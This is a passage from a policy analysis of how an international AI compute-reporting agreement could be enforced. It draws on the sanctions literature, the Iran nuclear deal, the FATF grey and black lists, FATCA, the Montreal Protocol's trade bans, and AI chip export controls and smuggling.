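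A country that has signed the treaty but not ratified it is not yet bound by its terms, but under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it must not defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to join. Moving chips to a secret site in the meantime might violate that duty, but failing to file reports would not.

A non-party breaches no obligation under the agreement by withholding cooperation, so other states cannot take countermeasures against it for doing so. They can still refuse anything they never promised, including aid, joint research and access to their cloud services where no trade commitment covers it. They can also ask the non-party to accept a narrower obligation in writing, such as reporting on a particular shipment of chips.

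Members that ban chip exports to another member can rely on its breach of the agreement and on its promise not to bring WTO cases. A non-party that belongs to the WTO has made no such promise and committed no breach, so members that want to restrict trade with it can rely only on the WTO's security exception. A state that expects to break the agreement is therefore legally safer if it never joins. Members can offset this advantage only by reserving something valuable for states that join.

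### What past sanctions achieved

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the record of economic sanctions. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known data in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, they judged that sanctions had worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about 34 per cent. Their third edition, published in 2007, extended the data to 204 observations. The success rate was still about a third overall, and about half where the sanctioning states wanted only a modest change of policy.

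They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. An essay in *Cato Unbound* based on the data explains that sanctions earned no credit for pleasing voters at home. Elliott acknowledges in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the scores are matters of judgment, that the cases differ greatly, and that the statistical models fit poorly enough to suggest that important causes are missing.

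In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to military force and found that in eight the target had not made the concession. Six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear. That leaves a success rate below 5 per cent across all the cases studied, including the failures. Much of the difference between the two counts comes from Pape's stricter rule that sanctions must have achieved the result without help from force. That rule would also exclude some combinations of sanctions and force that a government might reasonably want to try.

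Which figure is more relevant to AI depends on what the target state would have to give up. For an importing country that has neglected its paperwork, filing a chip count is a modest change, so the higher success rates are a fair guide. A government concealing a military AI training project would have to make a larger concession, closer to those that sanctions have usually failed to win.

Sanctions can also be useful without changing a government's mind. Thomas Biersteker and colleagues studied UN targeted sanctions, which are aimed at particular people, companies or goods rather than a whole economy. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* describes their database of 56 episodes. The researchers judged separately whether sanctions coerced the target into changing its behaviour, constrained it by denying it money or goods, or signalled disapproval to it and others. Sanctions were effective at coercing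 in about 10 per cent of cases, compared with about 27 per cent for constraining or signalling.

Most of these episodes concerned armed conflicts, so the percentages may not carry over to a compute or data-reporting agreement, but the distinction between the purposes of sanctions still applies. A chip embargo might never produce the missing reports but could still limit the size of a secret project. That outcome would be a failure if the only aim was to coerce the state, but a partial success if other states also wanted to slow a project they could not inspect.

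Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, notes that repeated statistical tests had found either no link or a negative one between cooperation among sanctioning states and the success of sanctions. He argues that coalitions without an institution behind them tend to fall apart because their members can profit from trading with the target. Research on a newer dataset, which covers threatened as well as imposed sanctions, fits this explanation. According to PoliSciData, only the involvement of international institutions and severe costs for the target were reliably associated with success at every stage. A body set up under an AI agreement could therefore help even if it imposed no sanctions itself, by monitoring whether members kept to the sanctions they had agreed.

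### Threats that never had to be carried out

A list of imposed sanctions leaves out every government that gave way before sanctions were imposed. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that most of the successes are among these cases. In the late 1970s, American laws began to require sanctions on countries that pursued nuclear weapons, which made the threat believable. Since then, sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes that were already under way, but they have deterred other states from starting one.

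Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deters states that depend heavily on the United States for trade and security from pursuing nuclear weapons. The governments that go ahead and are sanctioned mostly have little to lose, so sanctions appear to fail. Miller tested this argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, on a new set of American sanctions episodes, and on the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes, both of which stopped under American pressure.

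The finding is encouraging for a compute agreement because so many countries depend on a few chip suppliers. It also implies that the treaty should include penalties from the start, before any government has a secret cluster to protect. But building nuclear weapons takes years of conspicuous work, which gives a government time to weigh the threat of penalties. A state that already owns the chips for civilian use can start a forbidden or undeclared training run within days.

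Deterrence also depends on a state believing that compliance will bring relief, since a government under sanctions otherwise has little reason to comply. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States had weakened its own threats by punishing adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes (CNAS, 2019). Its examples were Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya.

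### Did sanctions bring Iran to the 2015 deal?

Iran is the leading case of sanctions followed by an agreement on inspection, and most of the economic pressure came from outside the Security Council. The United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to just over one million in 2013. Its currency collapsed, and its economy shrank by about 6 or 7 per cent in 2012.

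The events that followed are the best evidence that the sanctions on Iran worked. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions eased. Iran agreed to an interim nuclear deal that November and a full one in July 2015. It was vulnerable to the sanctions because its economy depended on selling oil through the international banking system. North Korea, which had much less foreign trade and was protected by China, endured severe sanctions without making a comparable concession.

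Others point out that Iran expanded its enrichment programme as the pressure grew. It had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when the first UN sanctions arrived in December 2006, and had installed about 19,000 by late 2013. Proponents of this view attribute the breakthrough to a change in what the United States demanded. The Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, but American officials indicated in secret talks in Oman, before Rouhani took office, that they could accept a limited programme. The final deal let Iran keep about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, so in their view Iran had bargained its way to much of what it wanted.

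The two readings are compatible up to a point. Sanctions gave Iran's leaders a strong reason to negotiate, and the American concession gave them terms they could accept. Events after the United States left the deal in 2018 support this. It restored its sanctions, and Iran's oil exports fell even lower than before. Iran responded by exceeding the deal's limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The economic pressure was at least as severe as in 2012, but the United States was now demanding far more, and Iran had just seen it withdraw the promised relief.

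Those enforcing a compute agreement should not count on having as much time as sanctions took with Iran. Almost 17 months passed between the European oil embargo and the interim deal, long enough for more than four doublings at the rate METR measured for AI, and Iran had already been under other sanctions for years. The terms of the bargain may be easier to reuse. Iran accepted close inspection of a programme it could keep, and under the example agreement states would similarly disclose their computing but keep it.

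### A simple model of the choice

The earlier rule, that a state complies if the chance of being caught times the cost is at least as large as its gain, does not distinguish between penalties that other governments must decide to impose and benefits that stop without a decision. Suppose a state gains *G* by withholding its reports. With probability *q*, other states impose a penalty that costs it *S*. It also automatically loses benefits worth *B*. It refuses openly if

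*G* > *q* × *S* + *B*

Suppose the gain from refusing (*G*) is 10, the threatened penalty (*S*) is 30, and the probability that the penalty is imposed (*q*) is 0.2. The penalty is three times the gain, but the government counts it as only 6 because it has a one-in-five chance of being imposed. If the automatic loss (*B*) is 2, the expected loss from refusing is 8, which is less than the gain, so the state refuses. If *B* is 5, the expected loss is 11 and the state does not refuse. Raising the automatic loss by 3 has the same effect as raising the threatened penalty from 30 to 45.

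The state could file a false report instead. If others catch a lie with probability *d*, and the state keeps its gain either way because the training run is already finished, lying pays if

*G* > *d* × (*q* × *S* + *B*)

With *B* at 5 and an even chance of detection, the expected loss falls from 11 to 5.5 if the state lies. Lying then gains the state 4.5, while open refusal leaves it 1 worse off and honest reporting leaves it at zero. The larger automatic loss therefore deters open refusal but not lying. In this model, a state is always better off lying than refusing, unless detection is certain or liars face an extra penalty. Real governments do refuse openly, perhaps because they expect to be caught, want to bargain or have secrets to protect that are not violations.

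The table starts from this case (*G* = 10, *S* = 30, *q* = 0.2, *B* = 5, *d* = 0.5) and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of lying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 5.5 | Lie |
| Detection rises to 95 per cent | 11 | 10.5 | Comply |
| Automatic loss rises to 15 | 21 | 10.5 | Comply |
| Chance of penalty rises to 60 per cent | 23 | 11.5 | Comply |
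| A proven lie costs a further 10 | 11 | 10.5 | Comply |
| Penalty arrives four years late | 7.5 | 3.7 | Lie |
| A veto removes any chance of penalty | 5 | 2.5 | Lie |

The row for a late penalty assumes that the government values a loss 20 per cent less for each year it is delayed. With a delay as long as the one before the first UN sanctions on Iran, the government would again gain more than it loses by openly refusing.

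The best remedy depends on the duty. Checks against sellers' records could make false declarations of imported chips quite likely to be caught, so a moderate automatic loss might be enough to deter them. Secret training runs are much harder to detect, and a 95 per cent chance of detection is not a realistic target. To deter them, the agreement would need to provide larger benefits that could be withdrawn, or penalise lying more heavily than silence. The heavier penalty works in the table because the state already loses by refusing to report. If it lost little by refusing, it would stop reporting.

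Because states that miss a report by honest mistake also lose benefits automatically, the agreement should restore those benefits as soon as the report arrives. Quick restoration also matters for a state already under full penalties. By complying, that state gives up its gain of 10 from withholding for a chance of recovering 35, the sum of *S* and *B*. If it thinks that chance is below about 29 per cent, it will hold out, as Iran did after 2018.

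When a veto protects the state, only the automatic loss can deter it. That loss would have to exceed 10 to prevent open refusal, and 20 to prevent lying if there were a 50% chance of detection. A smaller state's patron could replace some of what the state lost, so the benefit withdrawn would have to be one the patron could not easily supply.

Nobody can measure *G*, and it may be very large. A government that believed a secret lead in AI would decide its survival might put *G* at 100, and it would then withhold cooperation in every row of the table. For an honest state, though, part of *G* is the value of keeping unrelated secrets from its rivals. Confidential checks would reduce that part without the need for a penalty.

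## Could access to markets depend on reporting?

The automatic loss in that model has to be something a government would miss, and most governments would miss trade. An agreement could make access to its members' markets depend on filing reports. Governments already use this method against money laundering, tax evasion and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in all three fields it pressures countries that never joined the scheme.

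### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It began in 1989 with a paragraph in a G7 summit declaration and has never had a treaty (Trager 2026, *Foreign Affairs*). It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, although these have no legal force. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wants to copy the model for AI.

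In the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), experts from other governments evaluate each country's laws and how well they work in practice. This includes powerful countries. FATF members adopted an evaluation of the United States in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A country with serious weaknesses can go on a public "grey list", which means it has promised to fix them by agreed deadlines (FATF (2026)). It leaves the list after it completes its plan for fixing them and FATF confirms this on a visit.

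The "black list" is for the worst cases. In late 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports. FATF asks governments to make their banks apply extra checks to all three, and to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. (In FATF's usage, countermeasures are financial restrictions, not the legal remedy described earlier.)

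Banks often go further than the rules require. Trager explains that a bank that mishandles a risky customer may face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars, so many banks stop doing business in blacklisted countries. Grey-listing also raises costs and discourages investment, but according to National Law Review, it does not in itself require American banks to run extra checks on every customer with a link to the country. Much of the damage comes from commercial decisions, which don't require a government order and can't be blocked by a veto.

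### What listing does to money and laws

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the IMF, estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6 per cent. (They estimated each figure separately, so the parts do not add up to the total.)

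These effects are very large, and their cause is in some doubt. FATF doesn't choose countries at random, and the corrupt banks and weak courts that get a country listed might also drive investors away at about the same time. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to select control variables from a long list, but this helps only with measured differences between countries.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, draws on records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before, with little sign of an effect on trade. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, and foreign direct investment there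 rose to about $31 billion in 2023, a record at the time. Investors who badly want to be in a country will apparently accept its listing. This matters for AI because the Emirates is also building very large data centres.

The effect on legislation is easier to see. In June 2001 FATF warned Russia, the Philippines and Nauru that its members would take further measures unless the three countries passed significant laws against money laundering by 30 September. Russia enacted one in August and the Philippines on 29 September. Nauru's law did not satisfy FATF, which called for countermeasures that December.

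In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (*International Organization*, 2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that FATF listing led international banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. Some of these countries might have passed such laws anyway, since the Security Council had ordered every state to do so in 2001. By October 2018 FATF had publicly listed 68 countries and removed 55 of them after reforms, though FATF itself judged whether the reforms were good enough.

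### Where listing falls short

Countries have found it much easier to pass laws than to make them work. In its 2022 review, FATF judged that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But of the 120 countries it had assessed, it rated 97 per cent low or moderate at preventing money laundering through private companies. An AI agreement could similarly lead every country to require a chip registry by law, but leave the registries with few reliable entries.

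Poor countries have the most trouble meeting FATF's standards. Across the least developed countries, 84 per cent of the outcomes FATF assessed showed low effectiveness, its president said in October 2026, according to The Tribune. Banks may also leave a small, poor market sooner than a rich one, because they earn little there. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that FATF changed its criteria in 2024 to put fewer of these countries on the list, and agreed in October 2026 to tailor assessments to countries with low capacity. A similar list for AI reporting could limit the harm by restricting only large chip orders, so that a hospital or university in a listed country could still rent the computing it needed.

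Blacklisting has not changed much in Iran. FATF blacklisted the country in February 2020 and later said Iran had not completed most of the action plan it accepted in 2016, according to Iran International. In October 2026 FATF was still calling on Iran to make terrorist financing a crime. American sanctions had already cut Iran off from most international banking, so it had little left to lose from a listing.

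Russia changed its law within weeks of the 2001 warning, but it has been much harder to list since it became a member. FATF suspended its membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension was still in force in October 2025 (Interfax (2025)). But FATF has not blacklisted Russia, and banks respond to the lists rather than to membership. Ukraine proposed a blacklisting in October 2024, but countries including China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa rejected it, according to AML Intelligence, which cites Reuters. FATF decides by consensus, so a few friendly governments can protect a large state almost as well as a veto would. The European Commission put Russia on its own list of high-risk countries in 2025, which shows that part of a market can act without the rest.

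### Making companies report

The United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010 to find Americans who were hiding money abroad. A foreign bank must report its American customers' accounts or lose 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends. The payer must withhold the money, and owes the tax itself if it doesn't. The United States can therefore apply the penalty without help from the bank's government.

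The levy applies to the whole payment, so it can exceed the bank's profit. Suppose a bank receives $100 million in interest on American bonds and pays $90 million to its own depositors and lenders. A $30 million levy would turn its $10 million profit into a $20 million loss, and few banks could stay in the business on those terms.

In many countries, secrecy laws prevented banks from handing over the data, so the banks had a strong reason to ask their governments for a legal way to report it. More than 100 governments reached agreements with the United States that allowed the reporting, often through their own tax offices.

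An AI agreement could put similar pressure on data-centre operators. If an operator refused to report its chips and large training runs, members could charge it more for hardware or stop it from selling computing to customers in their markets. A commercial operator in Malaysia would find this pressure hard to resist even if Malaysia had not joined. A government that builds a data centre for its own military has no such customers and might pay the higher price for hardware.

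FATCA was also slow. Withholding began in July 2014, more than four years after the law passed. In 2018 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and was still not ready to enforce it.

### Closing the market to outsiders

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that have not joined it, even if they have broken no rule. Article 4 banned members from importing CFCs from these non-parties starting in 1990 and from exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. Members later also stopped buying non-parties' refrigerators and other listed products that contained CFCs.

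The ban has an exception that would suit an AI agreement well. Members may trade with a non-party if they decide together that it complies with the treaty's limits and it has submitted data to show this. An AI agreement could similarly let members sell chips to a state that chose not to join but filed the same reports as a member.

Every UN member had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, though the trade ban was not the only reason. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and China and India joined the treaty within the next two years. Substitutes for CFCs were also becoming available. When the treaty took effect in 1989, its members accounted for about four-fifths of world consumption, so a country that stayed outside had few other trading partners.

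A chip ban would probably need the WTO's security exception.

### Certification for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or AI projects, for compliance with common standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised hardware to those countries. Certification might require a country to adopt both bans, in which case each new member would add to the pressure on those still outside.

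The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell from a car or a piece of software which AI model helped to design it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with products made using CFCs but not containing any, and in 1993 they decided that banning them was not feasible. Export bans on chips are simpler because the controlled item is the thing being shipped.

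Trager's *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December 2026 develops the same idea into a proposal for a body that governments could set up within months by a summit or ministerial declaration. The body would write safety standards, which might forbid models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and require strict supervision of AI systems that develop their own successors. States would turn the standards into national law. The body would certify those that did, name those that did not, and ask its members to trade AI technology only with countries that qualified. It would check compliance using data from the companies that supply computing power to frontier models, and through agreements under which leading developers share information directly, rather than by sending inspectors into companies.

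States that followed the rules would gain access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals, according to Bulgarian news site Actualno's (2026) summary of the article. Data from compute providers could eventually become a global compute register, which would overlap substantially with the chip declarations in the example agreement.

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group, proposes a similar design in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026). She argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. Under her proposal, panels of experts from governments and industry would assess both states and companies by results rather than technical procedures, which would soon be out of date. Those that comply would gain market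 access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but thinks only a broader coalition, such as the G20, could make restraint last.

In September, Wagman (2026) added a trigger in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggesting that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, including unusual increases in compute use, and on which development steps to slow or pause if they appear. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance makes sense. Withholding data would do more harm under her plan than in a pure reporting agreement, because a state that hid its compute use could prevent a slowdown or pause from ever being triggered.

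### Who would play the part of the banks?

Trager would have companies that rent out servers and chips take on the banks' role, analysing activity on their systems and reporting violations. According to Actualno's account of his reasoning, providers would not need to fear losing customers to less strict rivals, because every member would impose the same duty.

Cloud companies are well placed to do part of this job because they bill for time on chips. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time, which would show up on the bill. A customer could divide the work among four providers so that each billed only 70,000 hours, so somebody would have to combine their records.

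Banks avoid listed countries because the business there is worth less to them than the risk of a fine, but that business may be worth far more to chip companies. The figures in the table are invented, except for the value of the chip order, which is $1.5 billion for 50,000 H100s at about $30,000 each. A seller with a 70 per cent margin would make roughly $1 billion on that order.

| Company and business in the listed country | Profit at stake | Chance of a penalty | Size of penalty | Expected penalty | Choice |
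|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a few accounts | $5 million | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | Leave |
| Cloud company with small customers and no liability | $5 million | 0% | – | 0 | Stay |
| The same cloud company with a bank's liability | $5 million | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | Leave |
| Chip company with an order for 50,000 chips | $1 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | Sell |
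| The same chip company under much harsher rules | $1 billion | 20% | $10 billion | $2 billion | Refuse |

A public list alone would therefore be unlikely to stop large chip sales. Governments would have to ban the sales or impose penalties far heavier than those that deter banks. Ordinary liability might be enough for cloud providers with small customers, but a provider with a billion-dollar contract would, like a chip company, need a ban or heavier penalties. Data centres cost billions, and their builders often borrow the money. Lenders might therefore also add pressure by charging more for a project in a country that could lose its chip supply, although no one has tested this.

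Companies do cut off access quickly when a government orders it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. This suggests that an order can work without years of preparation, and that one government can lift it as easily as impose it. Members of an AI body would want a common rule on when restrictions end, so that a listed state could not bargain separately with its main supplier.

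### If two blocs form

Banks fear losing access to dollars because they have no good substitute. An AI list would be weaker if a listed country could buy what it needed from a rival group. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The organization could become the basis for a trading bloc, though it is not one now. A country listed by a Western body might then turn to Chinese chips and cloud services. The two groups might also compete for members by asking for fewer reports.

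Trager would bring in the United States and China, which own more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, by giving them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. They would not be exempt from the rules. He expects their trading partners to draw them in, because membership would make it easier for the two countries to sell their technology abroad. But under consensus, either country could avoid the penalty by blocking its own listing, and could probably block the listing of a close partner too.

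He also thinks the body is worth creating without them, since American and Chinese companies would follow its rules to keep their access to Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want middle powers to make access to their combined markets depend on safety testing and independent audits. Such a coalition already has some political support. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

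The Montreal Protocol's members began with about four-fifths of the market, while an AI coalition without the United States and China would begin with less than a fifth of the compute. It would have to rely on its customers and its control of certain inputs to chip production. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* concludes that middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development, though they can draft standards and give them legitimacy. Reporting is less demanding than a pause, so companies might agree to it in return for access to a large market. A company could report on its commercial data centres and keep selling in Europe, but it could not report on classified work if its own government forbade this, whatever the European market was worth.

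### What a review of laws can reveal

Trager points out that laws are public, so the body could read American statutes and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. Such checks would be useful for the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, which depends on these rules. They would also help identify countries that fail to report because they have no law or office for it.

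Making market access depend on reporting would reveal almost nothing about a secret state project. A country could require every company by law to register its chips and then exempt its defence ministry. The original plan by Trager and his co-authors excluded AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, as Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. According to Actualno, the 2026 article accepts that the new body could not stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspection.

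Good laws could make such projects slightly harder to hide. If every private data centre had to register, a government would have more trouble borrowing a company's chips without leaving a record, and employees who noticed a gap in the records would know that someone was breaking the law. Certification could depend on the reports themselves as well as the legislation behind them. A country that missed a deadline, or whose declared chips fell far short of its suppliers' sales records, would lose its certificate until it explained why. But a government that runs its own data centres has no outside provider to report on it, and the only companies it still depends on may be those that sell it chips.

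## How much leverage does control of AI chips give?

Only a few companies can make good AI chips, and even a government that runs its own data centres needs a supply of them. The countries that host those companies could cut off new chips to almost anyone. How much this would hurt depends on how many chips the target already owns and whether it can make more.

### From lithography machine to finished chip

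Nvidia owns no factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The printed pieces of silicon, called logic dies, do the arithmetic. They need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory dies so that data can reach the logic quickly. A packaging plant then mounts logic and memory side by side on a shared base full of fine wiring. TSMC dominates that step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative at a similar scale or yield.

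The last column of the table draws on a study by Epoch AI of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

| Step | Main suppliers | Country | China's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | No advanced machines of its own likely until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, two generations behind |
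| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Domestic firms with uncertain yields |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | United States | Huawei, three to four years behind |

Japan also belongs on the list, because its companies supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals that chip factories need.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could, in the worst case, halt all production of new AI chips, since only a handful of plants would have to stop. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. A missing report would hardly justify stopping the whole industry, but because so few plants make the chips, suppliers can also refuse to sell to a single customer.

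### What suppliers could withhold

The simplest penalty is to stop selling new chips. Suppliers could also refuse spare parts and servicing for the chips a country already has. The United States has so far avoided this second step. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, issued guidance telling legitimate data-centre operators that they could go on using and servicing their installed chips until further notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

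In August 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended licence-free shipments of American equipment to foreign-owned chip factories in China. It said it would license what those factories needed to keep running, but nothing to expand or upgrade them (BIS, *News and Updates*). An AI agreement could treat a state that stopped reporting in the same way and hold it at its present capacity. That would spare the hospitals and banks that rely on its existing data centres.

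Cloud access is the quickest to withdraw, because a provider can close an account the same day. The American export rule of November 2026 limits this access by controlling the supply of chips to providers. As Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that offers Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has just under 16,000 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough customer information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that later starts renting them to Chinese companies on this scale needs a new authorisation.

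This is the closest existing match for an enforced duty to report on compute. A data centre that does not disclose its customers risks losing its next shipment of chips, and nobody has to prove what it is hiding. But the duty falls on companies rather than states, only one government makes the decisions, and companies must report who rents the chips but not what they are used for.

### How quickly would denial hurt?

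Since installed chips keep working, an embargo leaves a country standing still while others grow. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a country matched the record on the day an embargo began and then bought nothing, its share of the record after *m* months would be

2^(−*m*/7)

The table compares this with an estimated threefold yearly gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If the embargoed country kept up with those algorithms, it would get more out of its old chips each year.

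| Time since the embargo | Capacity compared with the record | What the same chips can achieve, compared with the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 3 times as much |
| 2 years | 9% | 9 times as much |
| 3 years | 3% | 27 times as much |

Some chips would fail for lack of parts. If a tenth of them failed each year, 73 per cent would still be running after three years, and the last figure would fall from 27 to about 20. An embargo would therefore heavily penalise a government that wants to keep up with the leaders, but would barely affect one that only wants to finish a particular training run.

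Withholding chips works faster against a country that is still building its data centres. A government halfway through building a large one has already borrowed for it and contracted for the electricity, so it would start losing money as soon as a chip shipment failed to arrive. Malaysia or Brazil would probably have a strong reason to file a missing report within weeks.

### What the controls on China have done so far

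China is the only large test of chip denial. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since 2022, but its aim has been to slow China's progress in AI, and China could not end the restrictions by providing a report or making any other concession. The United States has also repeatedly changed which chips it allows to be sold. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reported that in August 2025 President Trump said Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in exchange for approval. In December he allowed Nvidia to sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

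A January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chip sales to China. Nvidia's sales there could not exceed half its sales to American customers, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Beijing then delayed the chips. The first small deliveries arrived in August 2026, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these and similar chips to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite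 US approval* (The Straits Times).

Smuggling has offset a good part of the controls' effect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

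Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, and he attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, on a no-sale list after Nvidia had trouble inspecting some shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Smuggling by later buyers makes it harder to check declarations against sellers' records, because those records reliably identify only the first buyer.

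Chinese companies also rented computing abroad, much of it in Southeast Asia. The November rule is meant to stop this, and the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The study could not tell from these patterns whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre elsewhere.

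### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its total comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei has relied on foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

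Individual data centres also show the gap. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A lack of electricity did not cause the shortfall. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Chinese chips for the same power, so a Chinese site with an equal power supply would have about 40 per cent of the compute.

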